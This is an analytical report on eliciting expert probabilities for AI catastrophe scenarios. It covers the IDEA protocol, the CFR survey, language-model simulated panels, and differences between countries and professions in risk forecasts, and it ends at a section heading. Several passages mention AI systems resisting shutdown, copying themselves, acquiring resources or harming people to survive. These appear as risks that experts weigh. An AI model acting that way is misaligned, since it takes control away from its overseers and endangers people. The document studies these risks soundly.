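IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The protocol grew out of the Australian government's requests for better judgements about biosecurity, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, set out its steps:

1. **Investigate.** Experts clarify what the question means, look into it, and privately give a first estimate.
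2. **Discuss.** They see how their estimates compare. With a facilitator's help, they then question each other's evidence and sort out different readings of the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

The main difference from a standard Delphi is that the experts talk to each other. A confident speaker can dominate the discussion, but the private second estimate limits that speaker's influence, because someone who kept quiet can still disagree there. The experts don't have to reach a consensus.

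The conversation is particularly useful for catching misunderstandings. Lin might mention that she counted every time an AI system ignores its operators, even for an hour, while her colleagues counted only cases that cause enormous losses. Once they agree on a definition, she privately lowers her estimate from 20% to 5%. This lowers the panel's average from 8% to 5% and the budget for the loss-of-control scenario from about $69 million to $60 million. With a single survey, the planner would have spent the extra $9 million because Lin defined the scenario differently from her colleagues.

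For the probability of a single event, the protocol asks an expert for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then her best guess. If she gave her best guess first, she might anchor on it and set the other two values too close to it. Starting with the extremes also makes her consider the evidence on both sides. For a quantity, such as the cost of a disaster, she also says how sure she is that the true value lies in her range. If she says 70% for each of ten ranges, about seven of them should contain the true value.

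Background information can also anchor experts' estimates. Hemming and colleagues warn that even irrelevant numbers in a briefing may do this, so they recommend giving experts the briefing after their first estimates, in time for the discussion. In many Delphi studies, though, experts receive briefing materials at the start.

Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one discussion stage to a standard Delphi makes the answers more accurate. Much of the testing took place in a forecasting tournament about geopolitical events, whose outcomes could be checked, that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Some of the protocol's developers did this research. It's reasonable to expect a discussion to clear up misunderstandings about AI scenarios too, but it's harder to know whether it brings the panel closer to the right probability.

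A planner should also be careful with the "best guess", because the protocol lets the expert choose whether to give a mean, a median or the most likely value. Suppose an expert thinks a disaster has a 95% chance of costing $10 billion and a 5% chance of costing $1 trillion. She could reasonably give $10 billion as her best guess, but the planner needs the expected loss, which is 0.95 × $10 billion + 0.05 × $1,000 billion, or about $60 billion.

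Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare the procedure and another two to six weeks to question one group of experts. They advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Asking only for the probabilities of 24 risks under two policies would take 48 questions, so a planner who wants a proper discussion has to choose fewer scenarios or divide them among several groups.

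### Panels that span several countries

An international panel adds practical problems:

| Procedure | Language | Time zones | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single survey | Easy to translate, but respondents can't check what a word means | No difficulty | Easy to protect |
| Delphi | Experts have time to write in a second language, but someone may have to translate their reasons | Little difficulty, since rounds stay open for days or weeks | No names, though the reasons can give people away |
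| IDEA by video call | Fluent speakers have an advantage | Somebody joins at night | Experts see and hear each other |
| IDEA by email or web forum | More time to read and write | Little difficulty, but latecomers miss the discussion | Possible with pseudonyms |

In summer, 9 a.m. in San Francisco is midnight in Beijing. If a facilitator always schedules calls to suit the largest national group, the others will contribute while tired or not at all. Discussing by email avoids this and costs little, but according to Hemming and colleagues, it can take up a lot of the experts' time, engage them less and leave some arguments unresolved. Workshops usually win more acceptance for the results, but flying in experts from several continents is expensive.

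Anonymity probably matters most to experts whose government or employer has a public position on AI, and it is hardest to provide for small national groups. If only two panellists come from Africa, a comment about an African country's data-protection law nearly identifies its author. Saeri and colleagues published the answers only in aggregate and the comments without names, but they named many panellists as co-authors. Experts who needed to hide their participation could ask to stay off the list, and some did.

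A discussion in English may also bring back status effects, based on fluency rather than seniority. People who speak slowly in a second language can seem less sure than they are, and others may give their evidence less weight. A facilitator can reduce this by collecting written arguments before the call and giving each the same amount of time.

### Placing futures on two axes

Planners often build scenarios by choosing two big uncertainties and crossing them, which gives four possible worlds. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, did this for AI and the international order in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published the results in July 2026. One axis is how many actors can build the most advanced AI systems, and the other is how far countries agree on rules for them:

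| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated capability** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Diffused capability** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Each future falls into exactly one of these boxes, except for ties at the midpoint, which fall into none. The axes therefore avoid the double counting that is a problem in lists of AI risks.

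CFR used the axes in a single survey, with no feedback or discussion. In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each axis and said how confident they were in each answer. They saw the names of the four worlds only afterwards, so a name like "Contested Hegemony" couldn't influence their answers. They then ranked the worlds by how much each would stabilise or destabilise the international order. CFR did not ask how likely each world was.

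More than 80% of respondents expected governance to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. On capabilities, 54% expected diffusion and 46% expected concentration, and only 10% chose a value between 40 and 60. CFR interprets this split as a disagreement over whether better models will keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, or whether breakthroughs will make advanced AI cheap.

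Brandt and Segal also mention a more mundane explanation, that respondents may have had different ideas of what counts as diffusion. One end of the slider stood for two or three capable actors and the other for "dozens", so someone who expected eight had no obvious place to put the marker. The word "frontier" could also be misread. CFR defined it as the most advanced AI of 2035, but a respondent who forgot this and thought of today's best systems would expect many more actors to have caught up. CFR didn't collect reasons for the slider answers, so it's hard to tell how much of the split reflects real disagreement.

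The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so they don't translate directly into scenario weights. If every respondent thought diffusion had a 60% chance and moved the slider a little to that side, the count would put diffusion at 100%. The percentages also don't show how many respondents expect both concentration and fragmentation, the combination called Contested Hegemony. Multiplying 46% by 80% gives 37%, but this assumes that people's views on the two axes are unrelated. If exactly 80% expect fragmentation, the share who expect both could be anywhere from 26% to 46%. Counting the dots in CFR's scatterplot would give the actual share.

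The two axes are also correlated. More than 60% of respondents said that a serious AI accident would concentrate capabilities, and more than 70% said that it would make governance more coherent. One accident could therefore push the world towards Regulated Bipolarity on both axes. To account for this correlation, the planner would have to ask for the probability of each of the four worlds directly, perhaps once assuming an accident and once assuming none.

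The survey ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026, and drew 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. CFR emailed invitations to its individual and corporate members and to members of the Council of Councils, its international network of foreign policy institutes. Of the 232 respondents who gave details about themselves, 28% worked mainly in international relations or security and 17% in AI or computer science. Brandt and Segal present the survey as a picture of expert expectations, not a representative sample.

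The panel was old, which affected the result. People aged 65 or over made up 41% of those who gave their age, and only 32% of them expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected concentration, reversing the headline majority.

Respondents were also mostly based in North America (84%), with 5% in Europe and 3%, or about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. Brandt and Segal break the capability answers down by age but not by region, and seven people would hardly be enough for a comparison. The survey is therefore good evidence of what CFR's own circle expects from a contest between the United States and China, but it provides almost no information about what Chinese experts expect.

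### Language models as stand-in panels

Because recruiting experts is slow and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a language model five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona received the same evidence and gave an estimate with reasons. The model also acted as mediator, summarising the answers without attributing them, and the personas then answered again.

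Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so Lorenz and Fritz began with questions that have known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and had the panel estimate it from the results of other agents. Across three sets of tasks, panels that ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 (both since superseded) were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

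This is impressive, but two details limit its relevance to planners. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tasks, the correlation with the true values fell to 0.30 on one set and below zero on the other two. The panels were relying on information the models already contained about particular AI systems, and no such information exists for unprecedented disasters. The test also used only one round of answers, so it doesn't show whether the simulated discussion helps.

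Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI systems of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5 points. But the two panels differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the second. Whether a model agrees with experts can therefore depend on which experts the researchers recruited. In another study, on melting ice sheets, both models' estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

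Most of the personas on a simulated panel can misread a question in the same way. In a study of ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz wanted an estimate of the amount paid by victims who pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. Four of the five personas on each model's panel instead started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000 and the average over all victims. On a human panel, there is a fair chance that someone would have read the question differently and raised it. Here one model played all five experts and most made the same mistake, so their agreement looked like confirmation. The researchers found the problem by reading the model's reasoning, and after they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

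The choice of persona affected the answers less than the choice of model. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave first-round answers 2.4 points apart, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. A planner who wants more varied AI opinions would do better to use several models than to add personas.

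This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to simulate national groups. The personas that Lorenz and Fritz describe are all defined by profession or forecasting style, none by nationality. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, comes closer to a national application. Ross and Ross had one language model play five experts building scenarios for Germany's energy transition, and told the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words. But Germany was the subject of the discussion, and the experts differed only in their fields, such as regulation or infrastructure. Ross and Ross say that their method could be applied to any country, so the same model could discuss Brazil's energy policy, but it wouldn't necessarily reason as Brazilian experts do.

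A model told to answer as a Chinese AI researcher would probably draw on what outsiders have written about Chinese researchers as well as on what those researchers think. It might exaggerate a difference that commentators often write about, or miss one that nobody has written about. The analyst would also have to decide whether Lin's persona should be Chinese or American. Researchers would need to test such personas against real panels from several countries answering the same questions about the same scenarios, and a planner who had those panels would have little need for the simulation.

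## What is known about differences between countries

None of the well-known expert studies compares how Chinese and American AI experts weight the same risk scenarios. Such a study would be fairly simple. Researchers would ask a few hundred AI experts in each country how likely and how harmful each scenario is, then publish the answers by national group. Somebody may have done this for a government, or published it where few people have noticed. The familiar evidence comes from surveys with other purposes, from speeches and testimony, and from surveys of people who aren't AI experts.

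Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed specialists in the public and private sectors about the likelihood and impact of different AI futures. They offered the result as a template for planning with several futures at once. Respondents were more uncertain about a scenario with a powerful AI agent, confident in environments with many agents, and more concerned about alignment failures and AI systems that seek influence. The main results do not compare countries.

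The panel that Saeri and colleagues questioned covers more of the world, but it averaged only about seven people per country. Most of them came from North America and Europe, so many countries must have had fewer.

Researchers who wanted to run the missing study could adapt the questionnaire from *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), in which members of the public estimated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, but they would need to fix three problems first. The questions cover "the next decade or two". An event with a 2% chance every year has an 18% chance of happening within ten years and a 33% chance within twenty, so two national groups could seem to disagree about a risk because one usually read the phrase as ten years and the other as twenty. The likelihood slider also starts at 0%, which may anchor people. Finally, the introduction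 says that advanced AI is expected to transform society in the coming decades. Some experts would dispute this, and they might either answer as if it were true or lower all their estimates.

### When human-level AI will arrive

Grace and colleagues come closest to comparing national groups on the risk itself, because they report some answers by the region where respondents took their first degree. Their 2023 survey is part of a series, with other rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents estimate, among other things, when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is one definition of human-level AI.

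According to the figures usually quoted from the 2016 round, the typical respondent who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for the typical respondent who had studied in North America.

A similar gap appeared three years later. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and analysed 289 forecasts. They used a regression, which estimates how much one characteristic of the respondents matters while holding others fixed. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level AI in 49% less time than those with one from North America. So if a researcher trained in North America expected it in 60 years, an otherwise similar researcher trained in Asia would expect it in about 31. (The definition was a little easier to meet than in 2016: machines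 had to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.)

But the gap was no longer statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues added features of the survey to the regression. Only the wording of the question then had a clear effect. Some respondents got a probability, such as 50%, and named the number of years until human-level AI would be that likely. Others got a number of years and named the probability. The first version produced timelines 57% shorter. In a sample of this size, somewhat more of the Asian-trained respondents might have received that version by chance, and a regression that ignores the wording would attribute its effect to their education. The gap may still be real, though, because adding variables can make an estimate less precise, and the regional groups were already small.

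The 2023 round was much larger, with 1,714 usable answers to this question, and respondents trained in Asia again gave earlier dates, by 11 years. That gap is not directly comparable with the 44-year gap in 2016, because the 2016 figures compare Asia with North America and the 2023 figure compares Asia with everywhere else combined. The aggregate forecast also moved closer, from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023. If the gap had shrunk in proportion, it would have fallen from 44 years to about 23 without any convergence between the groups.

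The choice of question moved the 2023 dates more than the region did:

| Comparison | Difference in the date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| First degree in Asia or elsewhere | 11 years |
| Naming a year or naming a probability | 17 years |
| Machines can do every task, or can fill every occupation | 69 years |

The gap between the dates in the last row is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. A planner who compared American researchers' date for "tasks" with Chinese researchers' date for "occupations" would mistake this gap for a very large difference between the countries.

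The fourth round ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business publication, the date for human-level AI had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. These figures combine all 1,580 respondents, so they can't be used to check whether Asian-trained researchers still expect human-level AI sooner. The overall date was only 18 years away when people answered, so a gap of 44 years is hardly possible any more, but a gap of five or ten years is still possible.

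Attrition makes it harder to follow such a gap over time. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. Of those who replied, 14% had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, though the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. A study that tracks the same experts for several years could therefore lose the national group it was meant to observe. "Asia" also combines Chinese, Indian, Japanese and Korean training, among others, and the published gap could come from any of them.

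### Why the length of the plan matters

An earlier date for human-level AI raises the estimated risk in a short plan much more than in a long one. Take two experts who, like the pair in the earlier example, agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives and differ only about the date. One gives even odds of human-level AI within 18 years and the other within 29. Both think that the chance of arrival is the same every year until then and that the catastrophe would follow at once. Their chances of catastrophe are:

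| Period | Expert with the earlier date | Expert with the later date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 100 years | 9.8% | 9.1% |

Over a century, the two experts almost agree, because both are nearly sure that human-level AI will have arrived by then. Over five years, the period of our planner's budget, one expert's figure is more than 50% higher than the other's, even though their expected dates for human-level AI are only as far apart as those of the regional groups in 2023.

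### How much harm experts expect

To find out whether the regional groups differ about the danger as well as the dates, we can look at a question in which Grace and colleagues had respondents take the arrival of human-level AI for granted. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. These are the median answers in 2023:

| Outcome | Asia | North America | Other regions |
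|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Respondents trained in Asia were slightly more hopeful about everything except the worst case, for which all three groups gave the same median. The worst case (the last row) matters most to someone planning against catastrophes.

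The medians in each column don't add up to 100%, which can happen even when each person's answers do. A planner who divided each column by its total to get proper probabilities, as in the earlier example with ratings, would create a small difference between the regions. The chance of an extremely bad outcome would become 6.3% for Asia and 6.7% for North America.

Zhang and colleagues asked 373 researchers the same question in 2019, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. This differs from the 2023 figure by more than any two of the three regional medians differ from each other.

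Grace and colleagues also asked directly about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The regions did differ on this question, with a median of 10% for respondents trained in Asia and 5% for those trained in North America or Europe.

The earlier dates probably explain little of this difference. They could affect the answers, since this question doesn't tell people to assume that human-level AI will arrive. But two of the three versions of the question have no deadline and the third allows a hundred years, and over such long periods, as the two experts above show, 11 years matters little. The difference may instead arise because people asked for a probability like this tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a group's median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. In a group of 101 where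 51 people answer 5% and 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If one person switches from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

Something similar seems to have happened in the survey as a whole. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the most general version of the question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to the 2024 figures in Portfolio. The mean matters more to a planner who works with expected losses, but Grace and colleagues don't give it by region.

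Her original estimate of a 2% chance of losing control gave that scenario $40 million of her $90 million. If she concluded from the regional medians that Asian-trained experts see twice the risk, she would raise the chance to 4% and the budget to $55 million. But the published medians are also compatible with a regional difference like the change between 2023 and 2024, when the median doubled but the mean rose only 13%. In that case, she would raise the chance to about 2.3% and the budget to $43 million.

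### Three versions of one question

The extinction question came in three versions, and each respondent saw only one of them. The answers from 2023 were:

| What AI might do | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or a similar loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

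The second row describes one way the first could come true, yet respondents' median and mean answers were higher for the second. This may be the conjunction fallacy again, though the two groups had different people in them and part of the difference may be chance. The second row is also the closest to the planner's loss-of-control scenario.

The difference between the first two medians, 5% and 10%, is the same as the difference between North America and Asia. If a team in Beijing used the second version and a team in Boston used the first, they could report that Chinese experts are twice as worried as American ones even if the two groups agreed. The amount of thought people had given the subject mattered about as much. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little.

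Recruitment may also have differed by country. Payment clearly raised the response rate in a pilot test, so Grace and colleagues offered everyone $50, but in some countries the payment service only allowed people to donate the money to charity.

Respondents in the series also rate how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserve. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the answers don't separate these reasons. Publishing the percentages by country would therefore show a planner what experts in each country worry about, but it would not give her a probability or a loss to put in her table.

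### What Chinese and American experts say in public

The panels discussed so far include few Chinese experts, although there are many Chinese AI researchers. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, cite an estimate that 26% of the world's top AI researchers came from China in 2022 and 28% from the United States. Another way to learn Chinese experts' views is to read what they have already said. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", ran a similar search for the United States, and collected statements by senior academics, officials, and people at leading AI companies.

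Some experts in China and the United States have expressed much the same fears. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, would end in catastrophe by default. A network-security researcher at Guangzhou University described a scenario in which AI systems harm people to protect their own survival. In the United States, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate committee that powerful AI without safeguards could threaten humanity as a whole. Experts from both countries have also signed joint warnings, and both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems with controlling the most advanced AI systems.

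This is good evidence that the idea of losing control of AI isn't foreign to either country. It doesn't show how many experts in each take the idea seriously, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks. If two countries had 10,000 AI experts each, and 5% were afraid of losing control of AI in one and 50% in the other, a researcher looking for 20 worried quotations would find them easily in both, and the two lists might look alike. Wasil and Durgin say they did not set out to describe the debate over how likely or plausible the risks are, and they don't call their search systematic.

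The statements rarely contain anything that could be used as a weight. The Peking University scientists said what would follow if there were an intelligence explosion. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 1% could agree with them, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. Representative Don Beyer gave the only number in the American statements on extreme risk, but he used it to argue for prudence, not to estimate the risk. He said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance would be worth attention.

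People also choose their words for an audience. A company head who testifies before senators may want regulation, or may want to seem responsible, and an academic who advises a ministry may prefer to raise some worries in private. Silence is just as hard to interpret, since an expert who has never publicly mentioned loss of control may think it unlikely, or may have an employer who prefers that she not mention it. Researchers can at least reduce these pressures with an anonymous survey that asks everyone the same questions.

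Nationality also causes some trouble here, because the American statements include the Senate testimony of Yoshua Bengio, who works at the Université de Montréal. Including him makes sense in a study of what American lawmakers hear, but he would be an odd choice for a panel of American experts.

### Disagreement within one country

Wasil and Durgin's collection is more useful for showing that there is no single Chinese view. They describe the Chinese scholars who raise existential risk as an influential minority, and even these scholars emphasise different things. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering such things. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thinks a future superintelligence might regard us as we regard ants, but he argues that the main obstacle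 to living alongside AI lies in humans.

In a 2024 document on the security of generative AI, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards tells companies to be careful with systems that can deceive people or copy themselves. The main security risks it lists also include content that violates "core Socialist values" or encourages people to overthrow the state. An American expert asked about AI security risks would be unlikely to think of such content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a literal translation of a Western questionnaire could easily bring in concerns its designers did not intend. A description of a specific event, such as an AI system copying itself to other computers and resisting shutdown, would be less likely to change meaning in translation than a category such as "AI security risks".

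The evidence about Chinese researchers is also mixed. Survey respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did, but the 2026 interview study of AI researchers mentioned earlier found scepticism about rapid self-improvement among people familiar with Chinese AI research. Both findings could be true, because the survey respondents may have studied anywhere in Asia, many may now work elsewhere, and a person can expect human-level AI soon without expecting it to improve itself rapidly.

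Experts disagree almost as much in smaller and more similar countries. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

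Even on a panel of 50, a few such people can shift the average, as Lin did on her panel of five. If the other 47 had all given a number and averaged 5%, three answers of 70% would raise the average to 8.9%. The median would barely move, but it would not show that some experts consider catastrophe more likely than not.

Differences in who declines to answer can also distort comparisons between countries. If experts who feel ignorant usually decline in one country but guess in another, the second country's average will include a group that is mostly missing from the first.

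### Executives, students and the public

Large samples from many countries are much easier to get if the respondents don't have to be AI experts, but experts and the public can disagree a great deal even within one country. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, which Portfolio cites, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a forecasting project, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of its forecasts. For example, the median member of the public thought that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the experts thought 18%.

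Suppose a pollster finds the Chinese public 20 percentage points more optimistic about AI than the German public. To conclude that Chinese experts are also more optimistic than German ones, we would have to assume that the gap between experts and the public is about the same in both countries. In the United States, that gap was 39 points on Pew's question. If it were 39 points in Germany and only 10 in China, German experts would be more optimistic than Chinese ones. A planner can use a comparison of the two publics to anticipate how people might react to her plan, but she shouldn't use it to fill in her table.

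The World Economic Forum asks executives around the world to pick the biggest threats to their own country, so an executive in a country with a war on its border or a debt crisis may leave AI off the list while considering it just as dangerous as executives elsewhere do. The answers also can't be read as probabilities, because someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about the deepfakes she sees every week. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question, yet about half of the respondents to the 2024 survey gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. The samples and methods were different, but the two results don't contradict each other.

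Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities are probably the closest substitute for Chinese experts, because some of them will become AI researchers or officials. But most haven't yet done research or seen how a company tests its systems, and those who go on to work in AI may view it differently from those who don't. A fair comparison would need students of the same subjects at universities abroad to answer the same questions in the same year. Even then, the results would mostly be about the experts of the 2030s, and the planner has to spend her money before they start work.

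## Differences between institutions and professions

Even if the planner consults experts in only one country, she has to decide what kind to ask. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company staff and government officials are all reasonable choices. Some of these groups have given very different answers about the worst AI disasters. But the groups usually differ in more than their jobs, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from profession.

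### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts, many of them on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 80 were superforecasters, generalists selected for their record of accurate predictions. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, explained them, and revised them after team discussions.

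Nobody could wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so on the long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
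| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI experts only in the first column) | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, of all the dangers considered, the two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI and least on nuclear war.

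*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Impartial participants should have moved closer together as they shared evidence. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when forecasting distant dates because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk, though that could happen to anyone whose colleagues mostly share their views.

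The format of the discussions may be another explanation. Some participants blamed it in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They had argued in written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details.

The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement have put a lot of money and work into preventing AI catastrophes, so some of the experts may have joined the field because they were already worried. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

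People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear weapons and biological threats. A general tendency to see the world as dangerous would explain this, as would a habit of reporting tiny probabilities as larger than they are, but knowledge of how AI systems work would not.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of tiny probabilities. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds, a 750,000-fold difference. The two versions may also have differed in the example probabilities they showed. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that wording mattered less for the tournament, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems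 likely, but even a much smaller wording effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the professions.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. A planner therefore can't use this record to choose between their forecasts for 2100.

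### A second attempt to agree

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. These were the "concerned" and "sceptical" groups in the earlier example about belief and ignorance. The concerned participants were specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate still more than 160 times as high.

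Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point.

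The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered a broader set of harms, so part of the agreement may come from the wording. But the agreement also fits the sceptics' view that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The disagreement about speed still matters to a planner with a five-year budget, even if both groups expect the same outcome eventually.

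### Smaller disasters

The institute's newer results suggest that the professions disagree much less about harms short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public conducted from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. On this question, the median superforecaster was more pessimistic than the median expert, at 70% versus 62%.

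Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. These figures are approximate, since the median of a product needn't equal the product of the medians. The causes the two groups mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

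They also agreed on some political questions. Both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Both expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040.

The planner might use one of these comparisons to guess what superforecasters would say about her scenarios. Suppose AI experts gave her the original 2% for loss of control. If she divides it by eight, the ratio in the extinction forecasts, she gets 0.25% and cuts the budget for that scenario from $40 million to $8 million. If she uses the ratio from the 2026 question, she gets about 2.3% and raises the budget to $43 million. The 2026 question is closer to her scenario, which is a $100 billion loss rather than extinction, but it isn't close enough to rely on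 because it would also count an accident that kills 50 people and costs very little.

For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters have moved closer since 2022. It does show how strongly the experts' answers depend on the speed of AI progress up to 2030:

| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
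|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI only assists human workers, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best of them at mental and physical tasks. If members of two professions accepted these numbers but expected different speeds, their unconditional forecasts for 2100 could differ by up to a factor of five. A similar difference in expectations probably explains part of the gap in 2022. When superforecasters were asked to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, to about 1%. That was still a third of the AI experts' unconditional estimate.

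### Familiarity with the arguments

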